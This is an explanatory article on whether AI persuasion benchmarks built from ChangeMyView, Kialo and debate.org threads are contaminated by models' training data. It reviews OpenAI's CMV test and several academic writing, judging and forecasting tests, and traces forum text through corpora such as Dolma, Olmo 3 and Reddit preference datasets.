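# Training-data contamination in AI persuasion tests built on online debate forums

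## What are debate-forum persuasion tests, and what would contaminate them?

Persuasion tests for AI measure how well a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can change people's minds, or how well it can identify arguments that do. Researchers run them partly because a very persuasive model would help anyone producing propaganda or tailored misinformation. Such a test needs topics on which people disagree, human arguments for comparison, and ideally some record of which arguments worked. Public debate forums provide all of this at almost no cost. Three appear repeatedly in the research: the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView (CMV), the argument-mapping site Kialo, and debate.org, which has since closed.

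Developers train language models on huge quantities of web text, which may include forum debates. A test is contaminated for a model when the test's prompts, answers or labels are in that model's training data. The model could then score well by remembering an argument that already won instead of working out a good one. Whether contamination actually changes the score depends on how the forum works and on what the model has to do in the test.

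### How a ChangeMyView thread works

CMV opened in January 2013. The original poster writes an original post that states a view and the reasons for it in at least 500 characters. The forum's rules require posters to hold the view, be open to changing it, and be ready to discuss it within three hours. Other users reply, and a direct reply must dispute some part of the view or ask a clarifying question. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster answers it with a delta (∆) and explains what changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award in a comment and keeps a leaderboard of who has earned the most deltas.

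The Next Web's *Reddit’s r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019) describes a typical case. A poster argued that if hospitals can admit anorexic patients by force, they should do the same to overweight people. One reply said that hospitals admit anorexic patients because of immediate dangers, such as dehydration or an irregular heartbeat, and treat overweight patients the same way in such an emergency. The poster awarded a delta, repeated the point about emergencies, and said that it addressed a small part of the original view. A delta can therefore mark a partial change of view. The comment awarding it also tends to restate the argument that persuaded the poster, which matters a good deal for contamination.

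The standard research collection comes from *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016). It covers 20,626 threads from January 2013 to the start of September 2015, with about 1.26 million comments. Any CMV user can award a delta, but Tan and colleagues counted only those from original posters. They valued these deltas as labels because the person whose mind was changed awards each one to a particular argument. Several people also try to persuade the same poster on the same question, so a researcher can compare a reply that succeeded with replies that failed. Tan and colleagues knew of no other debate site that combined these features with posters who had declared themselves open to persuasion.

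Deltas are also scarce. In threads with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster, about 70% of posters awarded none. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát, 2023) used a smaller sample from the same corpus. More than half of the posters in that sample changed their view, but only 3,098 of 283,751 comments, or 1.09%, counted as persuasive.

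A delta is also an imperfect measure of argument quality. Tan and colleagues found that in threads with at least ten challengers, the first two challengers were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. A delta can also come several messages after the reply that persuaded the user, so researchers must decide which message earned it.

### Kialo and debate.org

Discussions on Kialo, which opened to the public in 2017, start from a thesis, and there is no original poster to win over. Users attach short claims beneath the thesis, each supporting or attacking exactly one other claim, so the debate grows into a tree. *GraphNLI* (2022), a paper on predicting whether a claim supports or attacks the one above it, says each claim is a self-contained argument because the site is strictly moderated. That makes Kialo tidier than Reddit, where many comments are jokes, asides or questions.

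Kialo users rate a claim's impact from 0 to 4, whereas CMV users award deltas. Kialo's *About Voting*, a help page for the classroom version of the site, tells users to consider how convincing a claim is and how relevant it is to the claim directly above it. Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie (2020), in *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact*, collected 47,219 claims on 741 topics, with 241,884 votes in total. Fewer than half of the claims had three or more votes. In one example, the thesis is that torture is an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners. The objection that harming a defenceless person is morally wrong received mostly top ratings, while a claim supporting that objection, about states harming people without due process, received mostly low ones. The same claim can also receive different ratings at different places in a tree. A Kialo vote therefore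 records how strong a claim seems in its place, without requiring the voter to report a change of mind.

Debate.org was closer to a formal debate. Two users argued for and against a proposition in up to five rounds, and other members voted. Voters gave their own position before and after the debate and judged which side did better on four criteria. *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) lists the scoring as three points for more convincing arguments, two for more reliable sources, and one each for better conduct and better spelling and grammar. The winner can be defined as the debater who earned more points or the one who moved more voters, and these may be different people.

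The debate.org corpus holds 78,376 debates from October 2007 to November 2017, with 199,210 votes. In *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020), Li, Durmus and Cardie preferred it to CMV because a larger audience judges each debate, whereas on CMV only the original poster does. But the audience's votes are noisy. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (2019), Durmus and Cardie found that voters' political and religious beliefs predicted whom they would favour better than the language of the debate did. The site has since closed, so nobody can add new debates to a debate.org test, and all of its text was online years before today's models existed.

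### Three kinds of test

Researchers build tests from this material in three main ways, and having memorized a thread would help a model differently in each.

In a **writing test**, the model writes an argument, and people or other models rate it. Suppose the original post is "CMV: Cities should ban private cars from their centres." The model writes a reply, and raters compare it with a Reddit user's reply, which serves as the human baseline, without knowing which is which. OpenAI's CMV test works this way, as does the experiment by Dönmez and Falenska (2025) in *I understand your perspective*. They gave three older models original posts from the Tan corpus, told them they had one chance to change the poster's view, and asked crowdworkers to compare the results with winning replies, meaning replies that had received a delta. They liked the corpus partly because its text dates from before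 2016 and so cannot have come from a language model. That is a sensible precaution for the human baseline, but it also means that the text had been public for years before anyone trained the models under test.

In a **judging test**, the model compares arguments instead of writing one. It sees two replies to the post about cars, one on deliveries to shops and one on disabled residents, and has to say which received the delta. Tan and colleagues built an early version for simple statistical classifiers. They paired each winning line of argument with the losing one from the same thread whose opening reply shared the most vocabulary with it, so that guessing would be right half the time. Their best-known result was 65.1% accuracy on held-out pairs from a later period, using features that compare a reply's wording with the original post's. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*,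 Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) asked models which side debate.org voters had found more convincing. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, was right 60.5% of the time, about as often as an individual voter agreed with the majority.

In a **simulated-listener test**, one model tries to persuade another that plays the audience. The listener might start by rating its agreement with the car ban at 8 out of 10, argue for a few turns, and end at 5. The score is the three-point drop. Both models' training data could matter, since the listener may also have seen the thread, including the part where the poster gave in.

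### What a model may have seen

Contamination has three degrees, each of which gives the model more information than the last. Asking only whether "the thread" was in the training data doesn't distinguish between them.

- **The original post only.** The model has met the question before. This is a small advantage at most, because the test shows it the post anyway.
- **The post and the replies.** The model has also met the arguments that people made, good and bad, with nothing to mark which of them worked.
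- **The post, the replies and the outcome.** The model has also seen who received the delta. For a judging test, this is the answer key.

On CMV, a complete copy of a successful thread contains all three, because the verdict is posted as a comment. The poster writes the delta under the reply that earned it, the rules ask for an explanation, and DeltaBot then posts a comment in the same thread naming the recipient. The outcome can therefore enter training data without a separate file of labels being leaked. A copy that stops early could easily have the arguments without the outcome. In the sample that Dambanemuya and colleagues studied, threads in which the poster's view changed had on average about 58 replies before a challenger received the delta.

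The outcome can also leak into the original post, because posters sometimes edit it after the discussion and may reveal that their view has changed. In their work on predicting which posters would change their views, Tan and colleagues removed marked edits and then dropped every post that contained the word "changed". A model trained on the uncleaned live page could have learned the outcome from the original post alone, though not necessarily who won the delta.

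Research datasets are another possible source of contamination. In a 2016 blog post, Tan describes the public download, which includes the full threads, a folder of matched winning and losing arguments, and a true-or-false field recording whether each poster awarded a delta. Tan and colleagues had collected their held-out threads after developing their methods on earlier ones, which guarded well against tuning a method to the test. But both sets of threads have been public since 2016, so this doesn't prevent contamination in a model whose developer gathered its training data after that.

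Kialo displays votes as a coloured meter above each claim, so a plain-text copy of a page may well contain all the arguments but none of the ratings. This is an inference from the layout, and a model trained on a research dataset that includes the votes could still see the ratings.

A researcher can give the model the date of the debate and tell it that it knows nothing after that date. Researchers can do this in the two tasks for which Rescala and colleagues published prompts involving a voter's background, and in other versions of such tests. The instruction may change how the model answers, but it does not remove anything the model learned in training.

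### From training data to a higher score

For contamination to inflate a score, four things have to be true of the same piece of text.

1. **It is in the training data.** A thread can be public and still not be there, because the developer never collected it or filtered it out.
2. **The model retains it.** Models do not store everything they train on. A model might keep the gist of the car debate, or a few phrases, or nothing that belongs to that thread in particular.
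3. **The test elicits it.** The model may retain an argument and still write a different one, especially if the test rewords the post or asks for an unfamiliar format.
4. **The scoring rewards it.** The remembered material has to earn more than whatever the model would have produced without it.

Scores are inflated only if all four of these conditions hold. The results of Dönmez and Falenska show why the last shouldn't be taken for granted. In 83% of cases, their crowdworkers judged the models' arguments more likely than the winning human replies to change the poster's view. A model that had copied the winning reply word for word could have expected only a tie with it, which would have lowered the model's score. Recalling the idea behind a winning reply and putting it in better prose might still have helped, but that is harder to detect.

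Even when most threads are in the training data, contamination can have little effect on the average score. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a thread has a 90% chance of being in the training data, that the model retains a usable amount of it in 20% of those cases, that the test elicits this material in half of the remaining cases, and that using it raises the score in half of those. Contamination would then raise the scores on 4.5% of threads. If each of them gained 20 points on a 100-point scale, the average score would rise by 0.9 points. The same 90% could inflate scores much more on a judging test, where the model only has to retain which of two replies won and every correct answer earns credit.

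## Which persuasion tests use forum debates, and do they check for contamination?

Of the persuasion tests that use forum debates, OpenAI's had the highest stakes because its results could affect whether a model was released. In early 2025, the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing catastrophic risks, covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in every area and would not release a model that still rated above medium after safety measures were applied. It based the persuasion rating partly on a test made from ChangeMyView threads.

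### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI (2024) described the test in the system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) for its o1 series, models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI collected CMV posts and human replies that had proved persuasive, then prompted models to write replies to the posts. Its example is a post arguing that visitors should take their shoes off by default, since shoes carry dirt and it is awkward for a host to ask. Human evaluators saw a post with one reply, from either a person or a model, and used a rubric to grade the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 evaluations.

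The result is a percentile score, P(M > H), which is the probability that the grade of a randomly chosen model reply (M) is higher than that of a randomly chosen human reply (H). Under this definition, the two replies need not answer the same post. The definition also doesn't specify how to count ties, which must be common with only five grades. If model and human replies were equally good and both spread evenly over the five grades, they would tie 20% of the time, and the model would come out strictly ahead only 40% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win would bring the score back to 50%. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear which method it used.

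OpenAI suggests reading the score as the model's percentile among humans, but this is a loose reading because the baseline consists of persuasive replies rather than typical ones. The evaluators also weren't the original posters, so their grades measure how persuasive a reply seemed to an outsider, without requiring that it change anyone's mind.

In December 2024, OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. It saw no clear superhuman performance, which it defined as a score above the 95th percentile, and rated o1 a medium persuasion risk. The next month, OpenAI (2025) repeated the test for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and placed it in the same band as GPT-4o and o1. It tested a near-final version, but the released version had the same base model, so this makes little difference to which forum text the model could have learned from in its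 initial training. A ten-point band is too wide to rank the models or to reveal a contamination effect of a few points.

In both cards, OpenAI describes the test without giving the threads' dates or reporting any comparison between the threads and the models' training data. A thread written after a model's training cutoff could not have been in its training data, so without the dates, an outsider can't tell whether the test included any threads the model hadn't trained on.

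The o1 card includes an evaluation of regurgitation, meaning the reproduction of training data. OpenAI reports that the o1 models scored at or near 100%, but the evaluation counted refusing a request to regurgitate as success. A model could refuse every such request and still reuse a remembered argument when asked to reply to a forum post.

### When the model can browse

In February 2025, OpenAI tested deep research, a model optimized for searching and reading the web. In the contamination section of its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI argues that browsing models need tests whose solutions appear nowhere on the public internet, because these models can look up answers that were kept out of their training data. The CMV test doesn't meet that standard, since its posts, replies and deltas are all on Reddit.

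OpenAI measured how much looking up answers can raise scores in a different kind of test, capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a secret string. People often publish their solutions to these exercises. With browsing, OpenAI's deep research model succeeded in 56.8% of attempts at college-level exercises. After OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online, the rate fell to 39%. It fell from 29.6% to 17.7% at the professional level, but only from 62.9% to 59.1% at the high-school level. The filtered rates were within the margin of error of the rates without browsing, so most of the apparent benefit of browsing came from finding other people's answers.

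Other tests in the same card showed little or no such effect. OpenAI labelled SWE-bench Verified, a published set of software problems, as contaminated, yet browsing did not raise the score. On a published set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, browsing added three percentage points. However, these comparisons measure only what a model gains by looking things up during the test. They cannot detect memorization, because a model that had already memorized the answers in training would gain nothing by looking them up.

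For many of its tests, OpenAI stated whether it considered them contaminated, but it did not do so for the CMV test. It also did not state whether the model could browse during that test, though it did for the two other persuasion tests in the card. OpenAI left browsing off in MakeMePay, where the model plays a con artist trying to get money out of another model, because the conversation required no outside information. It also reported a result without browsing for MakeMeSay, where the model tries to trick another model into saying a codeword.

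If browsing was on for the CMV test, deep research could have opened the thread, read the replies and seen which one had earned the delta. Its score fell in the same 80th-to-90th-percentile band as the other models' scores, so any gain from browsing wasn't dramatic, though a moderate one wouldn't show. The hacking results don't transfer directly to this test, because copying a winning reply doesn't guarantee a better grade the way copying a secret string guarantees a correct answer.

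By then OpenAI was already reconsidering how it assessed persuasion, for reasons unrelated to contamination. It wrote in the deep research card that real-world risk depends not only on the ability to produce persuasive text but also on how content is personalized, distributed at scale and presented to people over time. The influence operations it had detected on its platform often depended on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, neither of which can be measured from a single reply to a stranger's post. In April 2025 OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework and dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, leaving persuasion to be handled by its usage rules and investigations of misuse. That removed the main reason for running the CMV test on each new model.

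### Academic tests in which the model argues

Academic researchers still use forum text, and three papers from 2026 rely on CMV threads from 2013 to 2015. Some researchers have moved to live opponents. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues set Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates.

The nearest academic counterpart to OpenAI's test is the writing test by Dönmez and Falenska, who queried their models in December 2024, about nine years after the last thread in the Tan corpus. They kept 13,504 posts on social and political subjects and generated replies with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-turbo. They compared only GPT-3.5-turbo with human writers, on 100 posts. Three crowdworkers judged each pair of replies, with an 83% preference for the model's replies. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's percentile score, because the crowdworkers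 chose between two replies to the same post instead of grading replies one at a time.

Dönmez and Falenska discuss several limitations, including the length of the replies, the mix of topics, and crowdworkers having to guess what would have persuaded the poster. They do not consider in the main text whether the models had trained on the threads, but their analysis of style offers some indirect evidence. They used classifiers to detect social signals in each reply, such as trust, support or the sharing of knowledge. Nearly every model reply expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with a phrase like "I understand your perspective", whereas trust was the second-rarest signal in winning human replies. The odds that a reply conveyed knowledge were about 47% lower for model replies than for winning human replies.

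This is evidence against the models copying winning replies wholesale. But the classifiers would not have detected borrowed ideas, because they measure social signals rather than the content of the argument.

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) used CMV both to train a persuader and to test it on a simulated listener. It trained small models of 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and is rewarded, in this case according to how far the listener's opinion moved. Training used about 18,200 items from the Tan corpus. Testing used another 450 from the same corpus, 400 from args.me, and 75 from a persuasion dataset published by Anthropic. Args.me is a collection of more than 380,000 arguments from four debate portals, including debate.org.

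GPT-4o first turned each item into a pair of short opposing claims, for instance that AI will or will not replace human jobs. The persuader then had three turns to win a second model over to one of the two. Models sometimes agree with a claim and also with its opposite, so Han and colleagues had the listener rate both, each from 0 to 4, and combined the ratings:

S = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

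If a listener first rates a claim 1 and its opposite 3, its score is 0.25. If the persuader moves those ratings to 3 and 2, the score rises to 0.625, a shift of 37.5 points on a 100-point scale. Actual shifts were smaller. Averaged over three listeners and three sources of claims, the trained persuader built on Qwen2.5 achieved a shift of 17.5 points, compared with 12.5 for the far larger GPT-4o.

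The main text of the paper does not discuss contamination, but its test design limits the effect of some forms. Rewriting the claims removes the original post's wording, which might have prompted the model to recall the thread. There is no human baseline and the score does not use deltas, so knowing who won would help only in choosing an argument. Both the persuader and the listener may still have seen the arguments themselves in their initial training.

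The persuader probably did not simply memorize CMV arguments during its extra training on CMV. If it had, it should have improved most on CMV claims. But against the listener used in training, the Qwen-based persuader improved on its untrained version by 10.3 points on CMV claims, 10.2 on Anthropic's and 11.9 on those from args.me.

Before any extra training, all six models that Han and colleagues tried as persuaders moved this same listener further on CMV claims than on claims from the other two sources. GPT-4o, for example, scored 13.4 points on CMV claims, 9.5 on args.me and 7.6 on Anthropic's. The pattern disappears with the other two listeners, against both of which GPT-4o did best on Anthropic's claims. The CMV advantage therefore probably has more to do with how the first listener responds to particular claims than with contamination from the persuaders' initial training.

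### Academic tests in which the model judges

Rescala and colleagues built their judging test from 833 political debates on debate.org, with 4,871 votes. They required at least two complete rounds and three votes per debate, discarded 199 debates that were trolling, miscategorized or impossible to sum up in a proposition, and wrote a proposition for each of the rest. The models had to answer "Pro", "Con" or "Tie", so random guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 scored 60.5%, compared with 42.7% for GPT-3.5, 37.7% for Mistral 7B and 24.9% for Llama 2 70B. GPT-4's lead could come from better judgement or from having memorized more of the debates.

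Rescala and colleagues acknowledged that the models might have seen debate.org in training. They queried GPT-4 with 100 excerpts from the debates and failed to obtain any complete debate, but rightly added that this was not enough to rule out exposure. The test requires only knowing which side the voters found more convincing, and a model might well remember that, along with the gist of the debate, without being able to recite the long stretches of text that the check looked for. Of the researchers discussed in this section, only Rescala and colleagues directly tested a model's memory of the source text.

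Another of their tasks provides a little more evidence against contamination. They gave the models a voter's demographic details and asked which side that voter had agreed with before reading the debate. GPT-4 was right 42.8% of the time, slightly better than crowdworkers at 39.3%, while a conventional statistical model trained on the voters' traits exceeded 55%. If GPT-4 had memorized individual voters' positions and matched them to these descriptions, it should have done much better.

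*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) reuses the matched pairs of CMV arguments that Tan and colleagues published ten years earlier. Of the 4,263 pairs, 807 form the test set. Labruna and colleagues tested five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemma 3. When they showed a model both arguments and asked for the winner, it tended to pick the second regardless of content. They therefore had the model grade each argument separately from 1 to 10 and counted the argument with the higher grade as its choice.

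The models picked the winner in 53.8% to 56.7% of pairs when shown only the arguments, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the original post raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points. Labruna and colleagues attribute this to the importance of context, which is the natural explanation, although the post could also have helped the models recall the thread. The best result, 64.5%, came from having o3 grade each argument on six rhetorical strategies and combining the grades with a small classifier trained on labelled pairs. That is no better than the 65.1% that Tan and colleagues reported in 2016 with simple statistical features.

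Because of the risk of contamination, Labruna and colleagues also tested their method on two datasets they describe as more recent. One is the Anthropic dataset that Han and colleagues used. The task is to predict, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly a reader agrees with a claim after reading an argument. Labruna and colleagues' method had a typical error of 0.82 points, compared with 1.44 for the better of two simple prompts. They argue that contamination cannot explain the improvement, because the dataset came out after the models' training cutoffs.

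This argument has several weaknesses. Anthropic published the dataset in 2024, and developers released Gemma 3 and o3 in 2025, so the claim about cutoffs needs checking for each model. The other dataset, Persuasion for Good, dates from 2019, before any of the five models. The comparison also favours the paper's method, which includes a classifier trained on examples from each dataset, whereas the simple prompts involved no training. Even an uncontaminated second dataset would show only that the method works on unseen material, not how many of the CMV pairs a model got right because it had memorised the thread.

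Forecasting is a variant of the judging test. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) took 3,051 posts from the Tan corpus, cut each discussion off at a random point, and asked two versions of Llama 3.1 how likely the poster was to change their mind. Each version answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the answers into probabilities. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the poster awarded a delta, 0 if not), so lower is better.

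The larger model scored 0.312 and the smaller one 0.282, where lower is better. Both did worse than a baseline that ignored the discussion and always predicted the overall success rate, which would score about 0.231. After Freeborn and colleagues rescaled the forecasts using a small amount of data, the models scored 0.238 and 0.236, still slightly worse than the baseline.

Freeborn and colleagues do not raise the possibility that the models' training data included the outcomes of these discussions. Their closest caveat, which they call model circularity, is that they used language models both to forecast outcomes and to label the rhetorical strategies in the replies, so the models' assumptions could shape both. The threads had been public for about nine years when Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, but the poor forecasts suggest that the models could not recall many of the outcomes, since doing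 so should have let them beat the overall rate easily.

The same reasoning puts a rough ceiling on recall in the paired test. Suppose a model recalls and uses the outcome for a share r of the pairs, and does no worse than guessing on the rest. Its accuracy A is then at least r + (1 − r)/2, so r is at most 2A − 1. The best accuracy without the original post was 56.7%, which gives a ceiling of about 13% of pairs, and the best from a simple grade with the post included was 62%, which gives 24%. Sampling error on 807 pairs could move either ceiling by several points. The true shares are probably much lower, because the models must get some pairs right by reading the arguments.

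This ceiling applies only to recall that the models used when grading arguments. They may have stored more outcomes than this prompt brought out, and larger models may store even more. The ceiling also doesn't apply to writing tests, where a model could draw on a remembered argument without knowing whether it won.

### How the tests compare

The arguments and outcomes used in all six tests are public, so a model could have seen both in training, which is the fullest degree of contamination. The tests differ in which part of the thread would help a model and in what the researchers did to check for contamination. None of the tests uses debates from Kialo.

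| Test | Kind | Forum text | What recall could supply | Check for contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Writing | CMV, no dates given | Arguments, and which of them won | None described |
| Dönmez and Falenska | Writing | CMV, 2013–2015 | Arguments, and which of them won | None in the main text |
| Han and colleagues | Simulated listener | CMV, 2013–2015; args.me | Arguments for either side | None in the main text |
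| Rescala and colleagues | Judging | debate.org, 2007–2017 | The votes, which are the answer key | Queried GPT-4 with 100 excerpts |
| Labruna and colleagues | Judging | CMV, 2013–2015 | The delta, which is the answer key | Tried the method on two other datasets |
| Freeborn and colleagues | Judging (forecast) | CMV, 2013–2015 | The delta, which is the answer key | None |

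## How likely is it that forum debates are in a model's training data?

The companies behind the largest models publish little about their training data, so the evidence for those models is mostly indirect. But some researchers have described their data in detail, and their papers show that at least two groups of models were trained on text from CMV.

### Anthropic's preference models

The clearest documented case comes from Anthropic's own researchers, who work on the chatbot Claude. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained preference models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use a preference model to score a chatbot's answers, then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. Paying people to compare answers is expensive, so Askell and colleagues first trained their preference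 models on public data that already contained judgements of quality, including votes on Reddit.

They took the Reddit text from Pushshift, a public archive of the site. For each post, they built two comment sequences that were identical except for the last comment, and labelled the sequence whose last comment had more upvotes as the better one. This gave them 1.1 million training pairs. They used only the 50 forums they believed had the best text, and changemyview is fourth on their list. An even split would give changemyview about 22,000 pairs, but forums differ so much in size that the real number could be several times higher or lower.

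The training objective added two losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce:

L = λ · L(ranking) + μ · L(imitation)

The ranking loss is log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)), where r is the model's score for a sequence. It shrinks as the model scores the better sequence further above the worse one. The imitation loss is the ordinary language-model loss, which trains the model to predict each successive word, applied only to the better sequence. Askell and colleagues set both weights, λ and μ, to 1. Their models therefore learned which reply to a CMV post had won more votes, and were also trained to reproduce the post and the more popular reply. Ranking alone had transferred poorly to other tasks, perhaps because the models learned trivial features such as length.

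This data doesn't fully record which arguments changed posters' minds on CMV. Upvotes can come from any reader, not just the original poster. Askell and colleagues also removed comments by bots, which should have eliminated DeltaBot's confirmations. But a sequence could still have included the poster's own comment awarding the delta, so some outcomes probably remained in the data.

It's also unclear how much of this reached a chatbot. A preference model passes on scores rather than text, so a chatbot trained against one could learn to write the kind of reply that CMV readers upvote without seeing any actual CMV replies at this stage. The 2021 paper covers research models that predate the first public version of Claude, so it doesn't establish what later Claude models trained on.

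Askell and colleagues left out one popular forum, AmItheAsshole, where users judge who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, because it overlapped with a dataset of moral judgements that they used later in the same paper. So they checked for contamination only in the datasets they were using. That kind of check can't prevent contamination of a persuasion test that somebody else builds from CMV three years later.

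### The Stanford comparisons

Votes on CMV are also packaged in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains about 385,000 comparisons between comments from 18 subreddits, including 41,646 from CMV. Because older comments have had more time to collect votes, the dataset counts a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still scored higher.

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 lists the Stanford dataset among those used to train Meta's own preference models. The dataset supplied about 75,000 comparisons, roughly a fifth of the total. If Meta sampled the 18 forums in proportion to their size, about 8,000 of those comparisons came from CMV. The paper also compares Meta's preference models with an outside one trained on the Stanford data.

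CMV votes therefore probably influenced the chat versions of Llama 2. Dönmez and Falenska used one Llama 2 model, but not in their comparison with human writers.

### Bulk copies of Reddit

Archives like Pushshift let a developer download Reddit as a set of files instead of visiting millions of pages. Such copies have existed for almost as long as the CMV research. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) lists a corpus of more than 1.7 billion Reddit comments. Any full Reddit archive from after 2015 should include nearly all the threads in the Tan corpus.

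Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best-documented case of an archive being used to train a language model. According to *Dolma* (2024), the corpus's social media part comes from 378 million Reddit posts and comments in the Pushshift archive, dated from December 2005 to March 2023. That part has 80 billion tokens, a little under 3% of the whole. The institute trained the model OLMo-1B on the corpus.

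*Paloma* (2023), a paper on measuring how well language models predict different kinds of writing, ranks CMV twelfth among the subreddits in Dolma by number of posts, ahead of the forums for films and gaming. The cleaning rules probably raised CMV's rank, since they dropped comments shorter than 500 characters and people on CMV write long replies.

The rules for processing a dataset determine which parts of a thread a model could have seen. Dolma's developers tried three formats for Reddit: whole threads, partial threads, and every post or comment as a separate document. Small test models did best with separate documents, so the developers broke the threads up. They also dropped posts shorter than 400 characters, comments with fewer than three votes, and anything authors had deleted or moderators had removed.

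For a typical CMV thread, the result would look something like this:

- **The original post** passes the length rule easily, because CMV itself requires 500 characters.
- **A serious reply** often passes, provided it attracted a few votes. Short replies and unpopular ones disappear.
- **The poster's delta comment** often fails, since many posters explain their change of view in a sentence or two.
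- **DeltaBot's confirmation** is too short to pass.

Dolma stores each surviving post or comment separately from the rest of its thread. A model could have been trained on both the post about banning cars and the reply about deliveries to shops, but nothing in the format would connect them or show that the reply won. A long delta comment is a partial exception, because it may restate the winning argument and say that it worked. Because the corpus mostly supplies arguments without their outcomes, it is a bigger concern for writing tests than for judging tests.

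If another developer kept whole threads from the same archive and didn't filter out bots, its model would have been trained on the posts, replies and deltas together.

### Web crawls

Many corpora have no separate Reddit part. *Paloma* lists the components of two of them, RedPajama and the Pile, and neither includes posts or comments from Reddit. The Pile does include OpenWebText2, but that collection contains web pages that Reddit users linked to, not the users' own posts or comments. CMV posts could have entered either corpus mainly through the part that comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that most developers of open corpora use.

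A crawled page poses a greater contamination risk to a judging test than Dolma's separated comments, because it can keep the whole thread together, including the outcome. But it can also be incomplete, because Reddit shows only some of the comments in a long thread until the reader loads more.

Cleaning then removes much of what the crawler saved. The first stage of Dolma's web pipeline reduced 175.1 terabytes of Common Crawl text to 27.7, largely by removing non-English text and paragraphs that recur across many pages. Later stages removed pages with duplicate URLs, low-quality text and toxic sentences. The toxicity filter would remove more from heated arguments than from polite ones.

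Reddit doesn't seem to dominate the crawled text. *Paloma* samples the 100 domains with the most pages in C4, a widely used cleaned version of Common Crawl. These are mostly news, shopping and reference sites, and Reddit, Kialo and debate.org are not among them. C4 could still contain many thousands of pages from each, so their absence from the top 100 is only weak evidence that a given thread is missing.

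A forum can be hard to trace in training data even when the developer publishes its recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the same institute's newer models, lists web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematics and Wikipedia as the main sources of training data, with no separate Reddit part like the one in Dolma. CMV threads might be among the web pages.

The developers sorted those pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, repeating the best pages up to seven times and discarding the worst. They trained their quality filter partly on answers from another Reddit forum, r/explainlikeimfive, as examples of good text, so it might have rated a clear, patient CMV reply highly. But they also shifted the mix heavily towards science and software, which would leave less room for arguments about politics.

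Reddit text appears again in a later stage called midtraining, when the model trains on a smaller set of selected text. Of the 100 billion tokens in that set, 5.9 billion come from a dataset called Reddit-to-Flashcards. To make it, the developers took pairs of posts and comments from "academically-relevant" subreddits and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as multiple-choice questions. CMV may or may not count as academically relevant, since people there argue about philosophy and economics but also about everyday matters such as parking. If it does, the rewriting would have put posts and replies back together but changed their wording, so a search for the original sentences would miss them.

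This data has also been used outside the institute. AMD mid-trained Instella-MoE on the same mix, according to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). The three variants that AMD trained and averaged differed only in some science and reasoning data, so all three were trained on the rewritten Reddit text.

The developers of Olmo 3 removed test material from the midtraining data, partly because earlier research suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. Their tool searched for runs of words that matched benchmarks in their own evaluation suite. Like excluding AmItheAsshole, this protects the tests the developers already had in mind.

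### Research copies

Research copies are the most worrying in principle because they include labels. Tan's corpus has its own download, and ConvoKit, a Cornell toolkit for studying conversations, also distributes a version of it. The Stanford comparisons are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

A labelled file is unlikely to enter a general training set by accident. Research datasets are usually in compressed archives or formats such as JSON, and text crawlers mainly collect web pages. Dolma's developers took code from GitHub but filtered out files with extensions such as JSON and CSV, which would have removed most datasets stored there. A developer is more likely to add these files on purpose, as Meta did with the Stanford comparisons. Someone training a model to argue or to judge arguments would have an obvious reason to include them.

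Academic papers are a smaller source of contamination. Researchers often quote a CMV exchange as an example and say which reply won. Dolma includes about 40 million open-access papers, and the developers of Olmo 3 started from 238 million PDFs. The few threads that researchers like to quote may therefore appear in the training data several times, along with their outcomes, even where the forum itself is absent. A test built from the Tan corpus would be better without those threads.

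### Licences

Some developers have had permission to train on Reddit since 2024. Google agreed that February to pay $60 million a year for Reddit users' content, and OpenAI made a similar deal in May, according to Courthouse News' *Reddit sues AI startup claiming chatbot trained on stolen data* (2025). The deals give both companies easy access to newer threads, but don't prove that either trained on CMV, since they can filter out content they have licensed.

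The licences also came too late to account for older models' training data. OpenAI released GPT-4o in the same month it made its deal with Reddit, so the licence is very unlikely to have supplied that model's initial training data. If GPT-4o trained on CMV threads at that stage, they must have come from a crawl, an archive or a research copy.

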